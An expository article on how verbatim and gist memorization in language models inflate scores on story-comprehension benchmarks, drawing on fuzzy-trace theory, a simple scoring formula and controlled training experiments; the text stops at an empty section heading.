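# Verbatim and gist memorization in language model evaluation: telling memory from reasoning on story tasks

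## Verbatim and gist memory, and how stories are used to test language models

A language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In some benchmarks, the model receives a passage from a novel or television script and has to work out who is speaking, what a character is like, or who committed the crime. The designers want to measure comprehension, but many of these novels and scripts are famous and may well have been in the training text, so a correct answer can come from memory.

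Psychologists distinguish verbatim memory, which is memory for wording, from gist memory, which is memory for meaning. Most people who have read *Pride and Prejudice* remember that Elizabeth marries Darcy, but very few could recite the page on which she accepts him. Researchers who study language models have borrowed both terms.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory in the 1990s, partly to explain the odd finding that how well people remember the facts of a problem often has little to do with how well they reason about it. According to the theory, a person stores two records of an experience: a verbatim trace of the surface details, such as the exact words and how they looked or sounded, and a gist trace of the meaning. In an example from *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, an article on false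 memory, the red of a bank robber's jacket belongs to the verbatim trace, and the fact that someone robbed a bank belongs to the gist trace. The two traces form in parallel, so a person can lose one and keep the other.

The best-known evidence comes from word lists. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, that were all associated with one missing word, in this case *sleep*. When people recalled a list immediately afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people recall *sleep* because it fits their gist trace of the list. Someone who still has the verbatim trace can check the word against it and reject it. The theory therefore predicts that verbatim memory supports true memories and suppresses false ones, while gist memory supports both.

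If the verbatim trace also fades faster, true recognition should fall over time while false recognition rises. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*. They showed 190 Spanish students five words at a time, all related to a word that was absent from the list (*branch*, *pine*, *squirrel*, *forest* and *leaves* for *tree*). The students then picked out the words they had seen from a set of eight, either at once or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of a distracting number task. Recognition of the words shown fell from 93.4% with no delay to 79.6% after 27 seconds. Recognition of the absent word rose from 12.1% to 28.1%, even though the experimenters had warned the students about related words. Recognition of unrelated words never exceeded 0.4%, so the students were not just guessing more freely.

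This opposite movement is unusual over longer periods. Campoy and colleagues point out that in most recognition studies with delays of days, false recognition declines about as much as true recognition. A rival account, activation-monitoring theory, does not assume a gist trace. It holds that each list word activates its associates in memory, *sleep* becomes highly active, and the person mistakes the source of that activation. The two accounts can both be partly right. Campoy and colleagues prefer fuzzy-trace theory here because a single kind of activation does not explain, without further assumptions, why time would affect true and false recognition differently. The less contested claim, which also applies to language models, is that memory for wording and memory for meaning can differ, and that a well-chosen test can detect the difference.

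### The same terms for language models

Verbatim memory is a language model's retention of a source's exact wording, shown by reproducing or recognising the text itself. For example, a model might continue a novel correctly from its first sentence to the end of the page. Gist memory is retention of the content (events, characters, relationships, outcomes) without the exact wording, as when a model correctly describes the novel's ending in different words. *Memorization Over Reasoning?* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) applies these terms to tests of how well models understand fictional characters.

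Both definitions describe behaviour. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain why researchers settle for that in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization. Whatever a model retains must be stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but determining everything the weights store is not feasible. Researchers instead measure how much they can extract, which depends on the prompt and on the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. A model that fails to recite a page under one prompt may recite it under another, so extraction tests tend to underestimate memory.

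These definitions do not imply that the model has two separate stores. Reyna and Brainerd's separate traces are a hypothesis about people, which psychologists support with experiments like the one on word lists. A language model's initial training adjusts one set of weights to predict the next piece of text, in novels and plot summaries alike. Reciting a chapter and summarising it might use the same weights, different weights, or some of each, and the output is not enough to determine which. Jiang and Ferraro also caution that what looks like reasoning in an AI system may differ fundamentally from human reasoning, and they ran no human studies to compare the two.

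The analogy also fails because a person's two traces come from one experience, whereas a model can learn a story's wording and gist from entirely different documents. A model could learn the whole plot of a novel from reviews and a study guide, even if the novel itself were missing from its training data. A model's failure to recite a book is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the story.

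### Three routes to one answer

Suppose that a well-known novel contained this scene, invented here for illustration:

> Ines wiped the flour from her hands and looked at the hook by the door. The cellar key was gone. "Nobody has been in the house but us," said Tobias. It was the hottest day of August, and he had kept his coat on, with his right hand in the pocket.

The test question is "Who took the cellar key?" and the correct answer is Tobias.

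**Recalled wording.** Suppose the next line of the novel is: "I meant to put it back," said Tobias, and he laid the key on the bread board. A model with verbatim memory of the page can continue the text to that line and take the name from it. It uses the passage only to find its place in the novel. The scene could lose the coat and the hot weather with little effect on the answer, as long as enough of the original wording remained.

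A second model answers by recalling the plot. It cannot reproduce a line of the novel, but its training data included summaries in which Tobias steals the cellar key to get at his dead father's letters. The two names and the missing key are enough for it to identify the book and recall that event.

**Inference from the passage.** A third model has no stored knowledge of the novel, but it can still work out that only two people have been in the house, that Ines seems to be discovering the loss, and that a man who keeps his coat on in August with one hand in the pocket may be hiding something. This takes general knowledge, such as the fact that people take their coats off in hot weather. The definition allows general knowledge and excludes only stored knowledge of this particular source.

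All three models answer "Tobias", and a benchmark that scores only the answer gives them equal credit. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a factual question does not reveal whether the model memorized it, reasoned its way to it, or made up something plausible that happened to be true. A model can also combine these routes. In their example, a model has learned from training documents that one person is a student of another, and that the second person is a professor at a certain university. The model can deduce where the student studies although no document states it. Similarly, a model might remember only that Tobias lies a good deal in this novel and use that to interpret the kitchen scene. Its answer is then part gist memory and part inference, and a test that assigns every answer to exactly one of the three categories will misdescribe it.

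### The main story benchmarks

Four of the five tests below take their passages from published fiction or television. Only the last uses stories written for the purpose.

*TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) takes scenes from five American series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and replaces the main speakers' names with codes such as P0 and P1. The model has to match each code to a character from a short list. The input includes earlier scenes of the show, since more than 60% of cases in the paper's human study depended on a character's history. In one scene, a man asks a woman whether she minds if he and his friends invest in a comic book store. The solver can tell he is Leonard because an earlier scene showed Leonard discussing the investment.

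In PERSONET, the task is to choose which of five personality traits a character displays in a snippet of a classic book. Yu, Li and colleagues built the test from 33 books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library (*Personality Understanding of Fictional Characters during Book Reading*, 2023). The correct answers come from notes that readers left in reading apps at that point in the text. People who knew the book scored above 70%, compared with about 45% for the best model of the time. People who did not know the book did no better than the models.

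The CSI task in *Whodunnit?* (Frermann, Cohen and Lapata, 2017) uses 39 episodes of the crime series *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*. The model decides whether each sentence of the screenplay mentions the culprit, using only what has come before, as a viewer would.

*FriendsQA* (Yang and Choi, 2019) contains 10,610 questions about 1,222 scenes from *Friends*. The model answers each question by selecting a stretch of the dialogue. In one scene, Joey gets a woman's phone number. One question is whose number it is, and the answer is her name, Casey. Annotators had to write questions that had answers within the scene.

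*MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) contains 756 problems, and its best-known part consists of murder mysteries of about 1,000 words with two suspects. The researchers start from the solution, in which the murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has two of the three plus one irrelevant suspicious fact. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 breaks each of these facts into smaller clues and then writes a story around the clues. The story leaves some of the common-sense links between clues and conclusions unstated, so the solver has to supply them.

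### Why famous fiction is exposed to memory

Developers usually train language models on public web pages and books, among other sources, and the passages in the first four tests come from the same kinds of sources. Sang and colleagues used fan transcripts from a public website. Frermann and colleagues downloaded screenplays from another website and adapted episode descriptions from Wikipedia. The PERSONET books are free to download. Famous series also appear in recaps, reviews and quotations, which give a model more chances to retain their words or plots. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model was trained on a particular work. Jiang and Ferraro, for example, note that OpenAI has not disclosed the training data of GPT-4o, the model they tested.

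The tests differ in how much of the answer key is public. TVSHOWGUESS hides the speakers' names, but the original transcripts print them beside every line, so its answers are the most public of the four. A *CSI* episode normally reveals its culprit, so the full script contains the answer, and a good summary may too. The PERSONET answers come from readers' notes, mostly on Chinese translations. A model's training data is less likely to include those exact judgements, though it may well include essays on the same characters. FriendsQA includes the answer in the passage, so memory helps least there.

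Yu and colleagues put different books in their training and test sets, so that a system trained on their data would be tested on new characters. This works for a system trained on the books only through that dataset, but a general-purpose model may already have had all 33 books in its training data.

This problem is generally called contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test material or text equivalent to it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish two forms. An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate matches the item in content or logical structure but not in wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Their examples come largely from programming, such as two differently worded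 problems that both require flattening a nested list.

A web page that reproduced both the kitchen scene and its question would be an exact duplicate. A paraphrase of the scene with the same question would be a semantic duplicate, and a story about a missing ring and a guest who refuses to take off his gloves might be one too. The paraphrase can give a model the gist of the novel, but the ring story, which doesn't involve Ines or Tobias, can give it only a pattern of reasoning. A copy of the novel without the question fits neither definition exactly, but it is still contamination, and probably the most common kind in tests on famous fiction.

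Developers try to remove test items from training data, mostly by searching for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 or 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. These searches can miss a reworded item because it may not contain a long enough matching string. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to semantic duplicates they had already found, no single filter removed more than about 6.5% of them.

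Generated stories avoid much of this, at least at first. Sprague and colleagues argue that leakage matters less for MuSR because anyone can rerun the procedure to produce new mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues later searched the public training data of Olmo 3, including a 1% sample of the initial training data and all the data from later stages, and found nothing that resembled a MuSR problem. But the original 756 problems have been public since 2023, and any later model may have trained on them, so the protection that Sprague and colleagues describe depends on testers generating new stories.

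## How each kind of memory raises a score, and when that is an error

A model that knows some of the stories in a test can answer part of the test from memory and has to work out the rest. Let m be the share of questions that it answers from memory, and r its success rate when it infers the answer from the passage. Then

score = m + (1 − m)r

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model remembers the answers to 50 of them. It infers the answers to the other 50 and gets 30 of those, or 60%, right, so its score is 80%. With no memory of the stories, it would have scored 60%.

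Memory supplied 50 answers but added only 20 points, because the model would have worked out 30 of the 50 anyway. In general, memory adds m(1 − r), so the same amount of memory raises the score less for a model that reasons well. With m = 0.5, a model with an inference rate of 20% gains 40 points, and one with a rate of 90% gains 5. Memory can also reverse a ranking. A model with no memory of the stories and an inference rate of 75% would score five points lower than the model in the example, but 15 points higher on stories new to both.

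The formula assumes that a model uses its memory whenever it has one, and that the remembered answer is always right on the original question. Predicting scores on other versions of the test also requires assuming that r is the same for remembered questions as for the rest.

### Two models with the same score

Models A and B both score 80%, and for both of them m = 0.5 and r = 0.6. A has verbatim memory of half the test's stories, and B has gist memory of half. The formula predicts these scores on four versions of the test:

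| Version of the test | A (wording) | B (gist) |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 80% | 80% |
| Same stories, reworded | 60% | 80% |
| New stories | 60% | 60% |
| Reworded, with changed outcomes | 60% | 30% |

A reworded version of the kitchen scene in which Tobias has stolen the cellar key might begin with Ines brushing flour off her palms and noticing an empty hook. If the rewording is thorough, A can no longer match the scene to the novel's text and has to infer every answer, so its score drops to 60%. B still recalls who took the key and stays at 80%. On new stories, neither model has anything to recall, and both score 60%.

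To change the outcome, a tester could put Tobias in shirtsleeves and have Ines keep her coat on, with one hand in the pocket. The right answer is now Ines. If B still gives the remembered answer, it gets all 50 of its remembered questions wrong and 60% of the other 50 right, for a score of 30%. A scores 60% only because the wording has changed too. If the tester had altered only a few words, A might also have recited the old answer, Tobias.

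A tester who relied on rewording alone would therefore detect A's memorization but miss B's, although B answers just as many questions from memory. In *ConStat* (2024), Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev found a similar pattern in real models. They deliberately trained models on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and then tested them on a rephrased version. The test missed exactly the models that had trained on rephrased problems or had gone through the training data only once.

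B's scores on the original and changed stories determine both m and r. The original score is m + (1 − m)r = 0.8, and the score with changed outcomes is (1 − m)r = 0.3. Subtracting the second from the first gives m = 0.5, and dividing 0.3 by 1 − m gives r = 0.6.

Psychologists use the same algebra to study human memory, in Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure. *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes a variant in which people study words in red or green letters, then see them in white and have to call a word "old" only if it appeared in, say, green. People call a green word "old" if they recollect its colour or if the word merely feels familiar. They call a red word "old" only if it feels familiar and they fail to recollect its colour. The rate of "old" responses to green words minus the rate for red words estimates recollection, which takes the place of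 m, while familiarity takes the place of r.

The method depends on setting two influences against each other. In *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a history of Jacoby's work, Balota (2026) describes an earlier experiment that did the same. People read aloud 40 names of unknown people, and the experimenters then told them that none was famous. Those who had read the names while distracted by another task later judged them famous more often than new unknown names, while those who had read with full attention did so less often. Familiarity made people more likely to answer "famous" and conscious memory made them less likely to, so the experimenters could see both effects. A test on original stories lacks this opposition because memory and inference both lead to "Tobias".

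### Where the formula goes wrong

Jacoby's equations require the two processes to be independent, and Balota notes that this assumption has been controversial. The formula for story tests has the same weakness. Suppose a model remembers half the answers, mostly from the famous scenes, and these scenes also have the clearest clues. By inference alone, it might get 70% of the answers in the remembered half and 50% in the other half. Its average on comparable new stories would be 60%, but its original score would be 75%. A tester who put 75% and 60% into the formula would conclude m was 0.375, when the true value was 0.5.

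The assumption that a model uses memory whenever it has one is also doubtful. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a model became able to retrieve individual facts in different question formats. Once a fact was retrievable in one format, the researchers checked whether it was also retrievable in another by the expected point. It was in 72.3% of cases for multiple-choice questions, but in only 31.9% for completion tasks. The study tested isolated facts rather than plots, but the result suggests that m depends on the question format as well as the model and the story. A model might name the murderer when asked how an episode ends, yet not use that knowledge when labeling each sentence of the screenplay.

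Remembered answers can also be wrong. If memory is right with probability a, the score becomes ma + (1 − m)r, so memory raises the score only when a is greater than r. In the example, a model whose memory was right half the time would score 55%, five points less than it would by reasoning alone. Remembered answers are more likely to be wrong when they come from gist than from wording, since a model may have a vague or mistaken idea of the plot.

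Finally, a model may detect that a changed story conflicts with what it remembers. If B did not use its memory for half of the remembered questions and inferred those answers instead, it would score 45% on the changed stories rather than 30%. Jacoby's equations would then give m as 0.35 and r as about 0.69, which understates the memory and overstates the inference. A good score on changed stories is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can follow the text when it conflicts with its memory than that the model has no memory of the story.

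### When knowing the story is part of the task

B's extra 20 points are an error if the score is meant to measure how well B understands passages it has not seen before. In that case, 60% is the better estimate. Speaker identification tests are harder to judge because identifying a speaker requires some knowledge of the characters.

In one *Friends* scene from TVSHOWGUESS, Rachel worries about drinking coffee. An unnamed speaker tells her that he went through this with Ben and Carol and that one cup won't affect her milk. Someone who knows that Ben is Ross's son and Carol his former wife will recognise Ross. Sang and colleagues count this as a case that depends on the show's history, though a careful reader could also identify him by elimination, since the scene identifies the other two candidates. They annotated 318 speakers and found that 46% of the cases from *Friends* and 68% of those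 from *The Big Bang Theory* required knowledge of the show's history.

The benchmark's input includes earlier scenes, which in principle make stored knowledge unnecessary. But the systems that Sang and colleagues built left those scenes out and had to learn the characters from labelled training scenes. A general-purpose model that receives only the current scene must also rely on what it learned about the characters in training, so some questions become unanswerable if a tester forbids it to use what it knows about Ross.

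This justifies remembering the characters, but not the test scene. An annotator who had not watched the seasons in question still identified 98.7% of the *Friends* speakers and 89.8% of those from *The Big Bang Theory*. Gist memory, as defined, includes both background knowledge, such as who Carol is, and the answer itself, such as a recap's statement that Ross reassured Rachel about the coffee. The difference matters even more in the CSI task, where knowing how the investigators usually work is fair background, but knowing from an episode summary who did it defeats the purpose.

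### Does gist count as contamination?

In the first version of their paper, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) argued that gist memory should be the main basis for character-understanding tasks. A model that remembers what the characters are like and matches them to the dialogue identifies a speaker roughly as an informed viewer would, whereas one that recites the script uses nothing about the speaker's personality or relationships. In the revised version, *Beyond Math*, they contrast story understanding with mathematics and logic, where a solver should apply general rules and treat even a near-copy of a known problem as new. Understanding a story requires combining background knowledge with the text, so they want models to use memory but retrieve only what is relevant to the passage.

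That is a good argument for background knowledge. It is less convincing for remembered answers, which are also relevant to the passage, and the word "gist" covers both. "Selective" use would have to mean something like using only what a reader could know before reaching the scene, and a tester who sees only the model's answer cannot check that.

Spiesberger and colleagues take the stricter view that semantic duplicates also confound a score. They reason that a test in machine learning measures generalization only if the developers have kept its items separate from the training data, and that a paraphrase breaks this separation as much as a copy does.

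Spiesberger and colleagues also describe shallow generalization, which does not require remembered answers. Training on semantic duplicates of some items can improve a model's performance on other items of the same benchmark without a matching gain on related benchmarks, as they observed with MuSR's murder mysteries. In the formula, r rises rather than m. Suppose that training teaches a model how MuSR builds its mysteries, so that it looks for the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. Its score would then also rise on freshly generated MuSR problems, and a tester who used them as the "new stories" would not notice anything wrong. They say that such gains are confounded and therefore partly shallow, but they reject the reading that the gains are illusory.

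They studied programming problems, logic puzzles and generated mysteries, none of which requires prior knowledge of particular characters, so they disagree with Jiang and Ferraro less than it first appears. Both groups would presumably object if a model knew the solution to a mystery in advance. They would differ over speaker identification, where a rule against all overlap in content would also exclude the knowledge that the task requires.

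Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect, as an inflated score that does not generalize, rather than by what a model has seen. To detect it, they compare a model's scores on the original benchmark and a reference benchmark with those of other models. Their main reason is that people use a benchmark to predict how a model will perform in practice, so overlap is harmless if it does not distort that prediction. They also argue that training data from the whole internet probably contains examples of almost any task, which makes it unclear how much overlap should count. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the test, by choosing the model version or settings that happen to do best on it, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data.

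Under this definition, whether B counts as contaminated depends on the reference benchmark. B is not contaminated relative to reworded stories. Relative to new stories, its score is 20 points too high, which Dekoninck and colleagues would call sample-specific contamination because the gain remains after rewording but does not carry over to new samples of the same kind. B might also be uncontaminated relative to further questions about the same novels, since knowing their plots would help there too. That result is reasonable if B is meant to discuss famous novels, but someone has to decide what B is meant to do before applying the definition.

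Famous fiction is also a problem for this approach. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that if the comparison models are contaminated too, their method measures only the excess over that common level. Any large model is likely to know something about *Friends*. If they all know about the same amount, the method will not flag any of them, even if every score is too high as a measure of reading.

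For story tests, it therefore seems best to treat gist memory as legitimate when it supplies background the task requires, and as an error when it supplies the answer or when the claim is about understanding unfamiliar text. The effect-based definition helps check such a claim if the reference benchmark matches it.

### The case for broad coverage

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss what they call a fundamental objection to their project, which is that developers may not need models that generalize to unfamiliar tasks if they can include all common tasks in the training data. The practical usefulness of language models might even show that shallow generalization is good enough. A model that has memorized most of the books people ask about would then serve its users well, whether or not it could have understood those books from the text alone.

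They accept this as a valid aim, with two reservations. Developers who pursue it should say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate. And even perfect interpolation, or filling in between known examples, may not be equivalent in practice to handling something new.

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, made a similar distinction in a 2024 statement reproduced in a forum post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*. In his example, one pupil solves ax + b = c by recalling a method learned at school, while another, who knows only basic arithmetic, devises the method. Both get the answer, but Chollet considers the second ability far more valuable because it lets someone deal with new situations. His claim that language models lacked this ability is now dated, but the distinction does not depend on it. The forum poster suspects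 that the two pupils differ only in degree.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the world is too big for a language model to be taught everything in advance and never have to learn on the job (*Richard Sutton*, interview with Dwarkesh Patel, September 2025). A worker becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues and what they like, and nobody could have put all of that into the training data.

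Suppose 90% of the questions that B's users ask are about stories it knows as well as those in the test, and the other 10% are about new ones. By the formula, B will answer about 78% correctly overall, so the published score of 80% is close enough. But if a publisher uses B to assess unpublished manuscripts, only about 60% of its answers will be correct.

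## Training experiments: when models keep the words, the content or both

Models A and B in the previous section are hypothetical. To find out whether real models can have one kind of memory without the other, some researchers control which texts a model is trained on, how often each text appears and in how many wordings. They then test the model separately for memory of the wording and of the content.

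### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each six facts: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city they work in. Each person had one six-sentence biography that gave the facts in that order. Anya Briar Forger's begins with her full name and birth date. The other sentences call her "she", and the fifth gives her employer, Meta Platforms.

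They trained a small model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on these biographies alone, for 540 passes. After training, it predicted the start of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time as it read through a biography. They then trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people. When they tested it on the same questions about the other half, it got 9.7% right.

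The model could learn to answer the training questions almost perfectly, so the question format was not the obstacle. It had also read the other people's biographies hundreds of times. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way. What helped was giving each person more than one version of the biography:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
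|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted a simple classifier to predict the facts from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, at points before the word just ahead of the employer's name. At that word, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that came before it (born on this date, studied at that university) and not to Anya. This also explains why the model did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, since the birth date was the only fact that always came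 directly after the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict almost all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

The first model is close to model A, with the wording and very little usable content. Its memory could still raise its score on a story test, because a benchmark like TVSHOWGUESS supplies the passage, which can prompt the model to recall the wording. The model might fail to answer "Who took the cellar key?" without any text, but if given the start of the kitchen scene, it might continue to the line in which Tobias puts the key on the bread board.

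Such an extreme split is unlikely for famous fiction, which reviewers, fans and students describe in many different ways. It is more plausible for an obscure novel that exists online in one edition. Even then, other texts may help the model answer questions about the novel. When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some people in the training data, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with a single biography.

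### Missing content or a missing way to reach it

A model may also fail a question because it has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it in that form. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggests that the timing of the questions matters. When they mixed questions about half the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography.

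In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, "The capital of A is B." The other saw it in five forms, including a question and a command. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, all as statements, and could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the copy trained on five forms got 97.7% right and the copy trained only on statements got 0.0%.

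The second copy did have the facts. It got 94.8% right when the researchers reworded the list entry to end in "is", and 96.3% when they left the request alone but replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with its state after the matching statement. Four times as much training on the statements did not improve its accuracy on the list entries. Earlier practice with other request forms helped even when all the capitals in the practice material were wrong, so the model must have been learning how to respond to a kind of request.

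*Learning a Fact* doesn't overturn the biography experiment. Its facts are single sentences in which the country comes just before the capital, so a model can easily link the two. In the biographies, three sentences separate the name from the employer, and the classifier found no link. But Allen-Zhu and Li needed the classifier to make that case, because the failed questions alone would not have been enough, and such a simple classifier could have missed facts stored in a more complicated way.

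*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports more encouraging results for facts that a model has learned by heart. In one version of the experiment, models first memorized pairs of items joined only by a special token. They then trained briefly on 50 of the pairs in each category, written with one meaningful phrasing. Afterwards they could retrieve the other 50 pairs, even with new phrasings, and the pairs they had memorized better also generalized better. This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who also taught the facts first and the questions later. The most likely reason is that a bare pair links the two items directly, whereas a fixed biography buries the link in other text.

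In story tests, a wrong answer to a plot question is therefore rather weak evidence that the model has not memorized the plot. A model that fails on "Culprit in the cellar key scene:" might succeed on "The person who took the cellar key is". A tester should try several forms of the prompt before concluding that gist memory is absent.

### Invented events in several kinds of document

The biographies are formulaic and don't much resemble real text. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material. GPT-4o invented 100 events, including the first trial of a "Ring of Silence Protocol" at a place called Lake Ypsilon. For each event, it wrote a structured fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes, then turned the sheet into 15 documents: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote questions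 about the documents, and the researchers kept 3,036 that GPT-4o could not answer without the text.

The researchers continued training several models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on a mixture of 5% invented material and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% invented material, however, the models memorized the wording right away, with no period in which they also got better at predicting related documents they had not read.

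The models memorized the fact sheets almost immediately but improved least on questions about the events. They improved most with the varied documents, and did so before they could recite them all. This agrees with the biography experiment, but the sheets and documents differed in more than variety. The training set had only about 66 fact sheets, against roughly 1,000 documents, so at a constant 5% the models reread each sheet far more often. The repetition, the list format and the lack of variety could each explain the poor result.

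A larger complication is that accuracy also rose on events left out of training. In one experiment, the researchers left out a third of the events completely, then gave Llama-3.1-8B four-option multiple-choice questions about all of them. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events included in training and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the others. Including an event therefore added about half a percentage point to a gain of 13, and with some 3,000 questions a difference that small could easily be chance.

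This is partly because many questions had poor wrong options. The researchers drew these from the answers to other questions, and one phrase, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions, including some that began with "Who". The untrained model often chose it. Training on the invented documents taught the model to avoid it, whichever event the question was about. Other questions had two nearly identical options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", so a model that knew the answer could still choose the wrong option.

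But when Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the cases where the model had only dropped "Western and Eastern", the pattern remained. Of the questions it initially got wrong, the model learned to answer 21% of those about events in its training data and 19% of those about the other events. The researchers conclude that it learned few individual facts and mostly learned what such documents and answers look like. In the earlier formula, r rose and m barely did, much as in models fine-tuned on duplicates of MuSR problems.

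A more sensitive measure, the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers, did show some learning of content. It was higher when training included documents about every event than when it left some events out. Even so, without the untouched events for comparison, the 13-point gain would have looked like the result of remembering facts. Experiments that test a model on stories it was trained on also need a comparison group of similar stories it has not read.

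### Controlled numbers of copies

In both experiments, the material formed a much larger share of the training data than any one book does in practice. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary conditions. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For each model, they trained a second on the same text plus a collection of inserted passages, biographies, chats and test questions, which made up less than 0.1% of the total. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. If a model does better on the items with 16 copies than on those with none, the copies must be the cause, not some quality that makes those texts easier to remember.

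**Wording.** To test memory for wording alone, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted one of each pair into the training data, and later checked which one the model rated as more probable. The inserted sentence began to get the higher probability after only four copies. Recitation is a much less sensitive test. With Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned noticeably higher probability to text it had seen four times, but it did not recite more of that text until it had seen 16 copies.

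They also compared Project Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads to books with fewer than 100. They expected the models to memorize passages from the popular books better, since web pages discuss those books more. The smaller model showed no difference, and the larger one recited only slightly more of the popular books. Discussion of a book seems to do little to help a model memorize its exact words. It should help more with the plot, which this test did not cover. Models probably memorize a famous novel's wording mainly because so many copies of it exist.

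**Exact copies and paraphrases.** The inserted biographies described invented people, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. One set of models read the same text each time, and a second set read a different paraphrase each time. When the test gave the whole biography except one fact and asked the model to choose that fact from a list, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies got 100% right, against 89% for the one trained on paraphrases. When the test gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for people whose biographies it had seen many times. These two are the nearest real equivalent of models A and B, since each did better on the test that suited what it had read. But the result depended on model size and format. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the facts in its own words at all.

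The models with exact copies also had trouble with order, as Allen-Zhu and Li's did. Given only a name and nationality, they were generally worse at facts that came later in the biography. Each biography ended with a long identification number, which the models could complete from the preceding text but not from the name.

**Dialogue and character.** One of the less prominent results bears directly on tests of character. Wei and colleagues inserted chats in which people had played assigned roles, such as a keen dancer who can't stand country music. The chats included a username for the speaker but not the description of the role. The models memorized the conversations, but they did little better than chance at matching a username to one of ten role descriptions. In the reverse task, choosing the username for a description, the best result was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. So a model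 that can recite a character's lines may have learned little about the character from them. A model's knowledge of Ross in *Friends*, for example, may come more from fan pages than from the scripts.

**Test questions.** For three of the inserted benchmarks, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on that question in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks rose little or not at all, and on WinoGrande it fell. In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank with one of two names or things, and the sentences come in pairs. In an invented example, the answer to "Ines lent Tobias her coat because ___ was cold" is Tobias, and if "cold" becomes "warm" it is Ines. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on completely new questions, as one would expect if they were repeating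 the memorized answer. Model B shows the same drop on stories with changed outcomes.

Changing the format had a similar effect. When models trained on a WinoGrande question in multiple-choice form were tested on it in fill-in form, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose.

This differs from *FictionalQA*, where the gain spread to questions about events the models had not read about. Wei and colleagues suggest that when a huge training set contains only a handful of test questions, a model can memorize them but not learn the task. In *FictionalQA*, one sample in twenty was invented material, and it came at the end of training, so the models had a much better chance to pick up its general style.

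One apparent exception came from a design error. On ELLie, a test of incomplete sentences, models trained with inserted questions scored above 50% on questions they had supposedly never seen, while matched models without the insertions scored almost zero. The researchers then noticed that many of the supposedly unseen questions shared their first sentence with inserted ones. Story benchmarks have the same overlap because they often ask several questions about one scene, so keeping test material unseen requires holding out whole stories.

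The exact thresholds will not apply to current commercial models. In *Hubble*, the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller one did, while a larger training set weakened memorization at any given number of copies. Timing also mattered. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them.

### Whether wording has its own store

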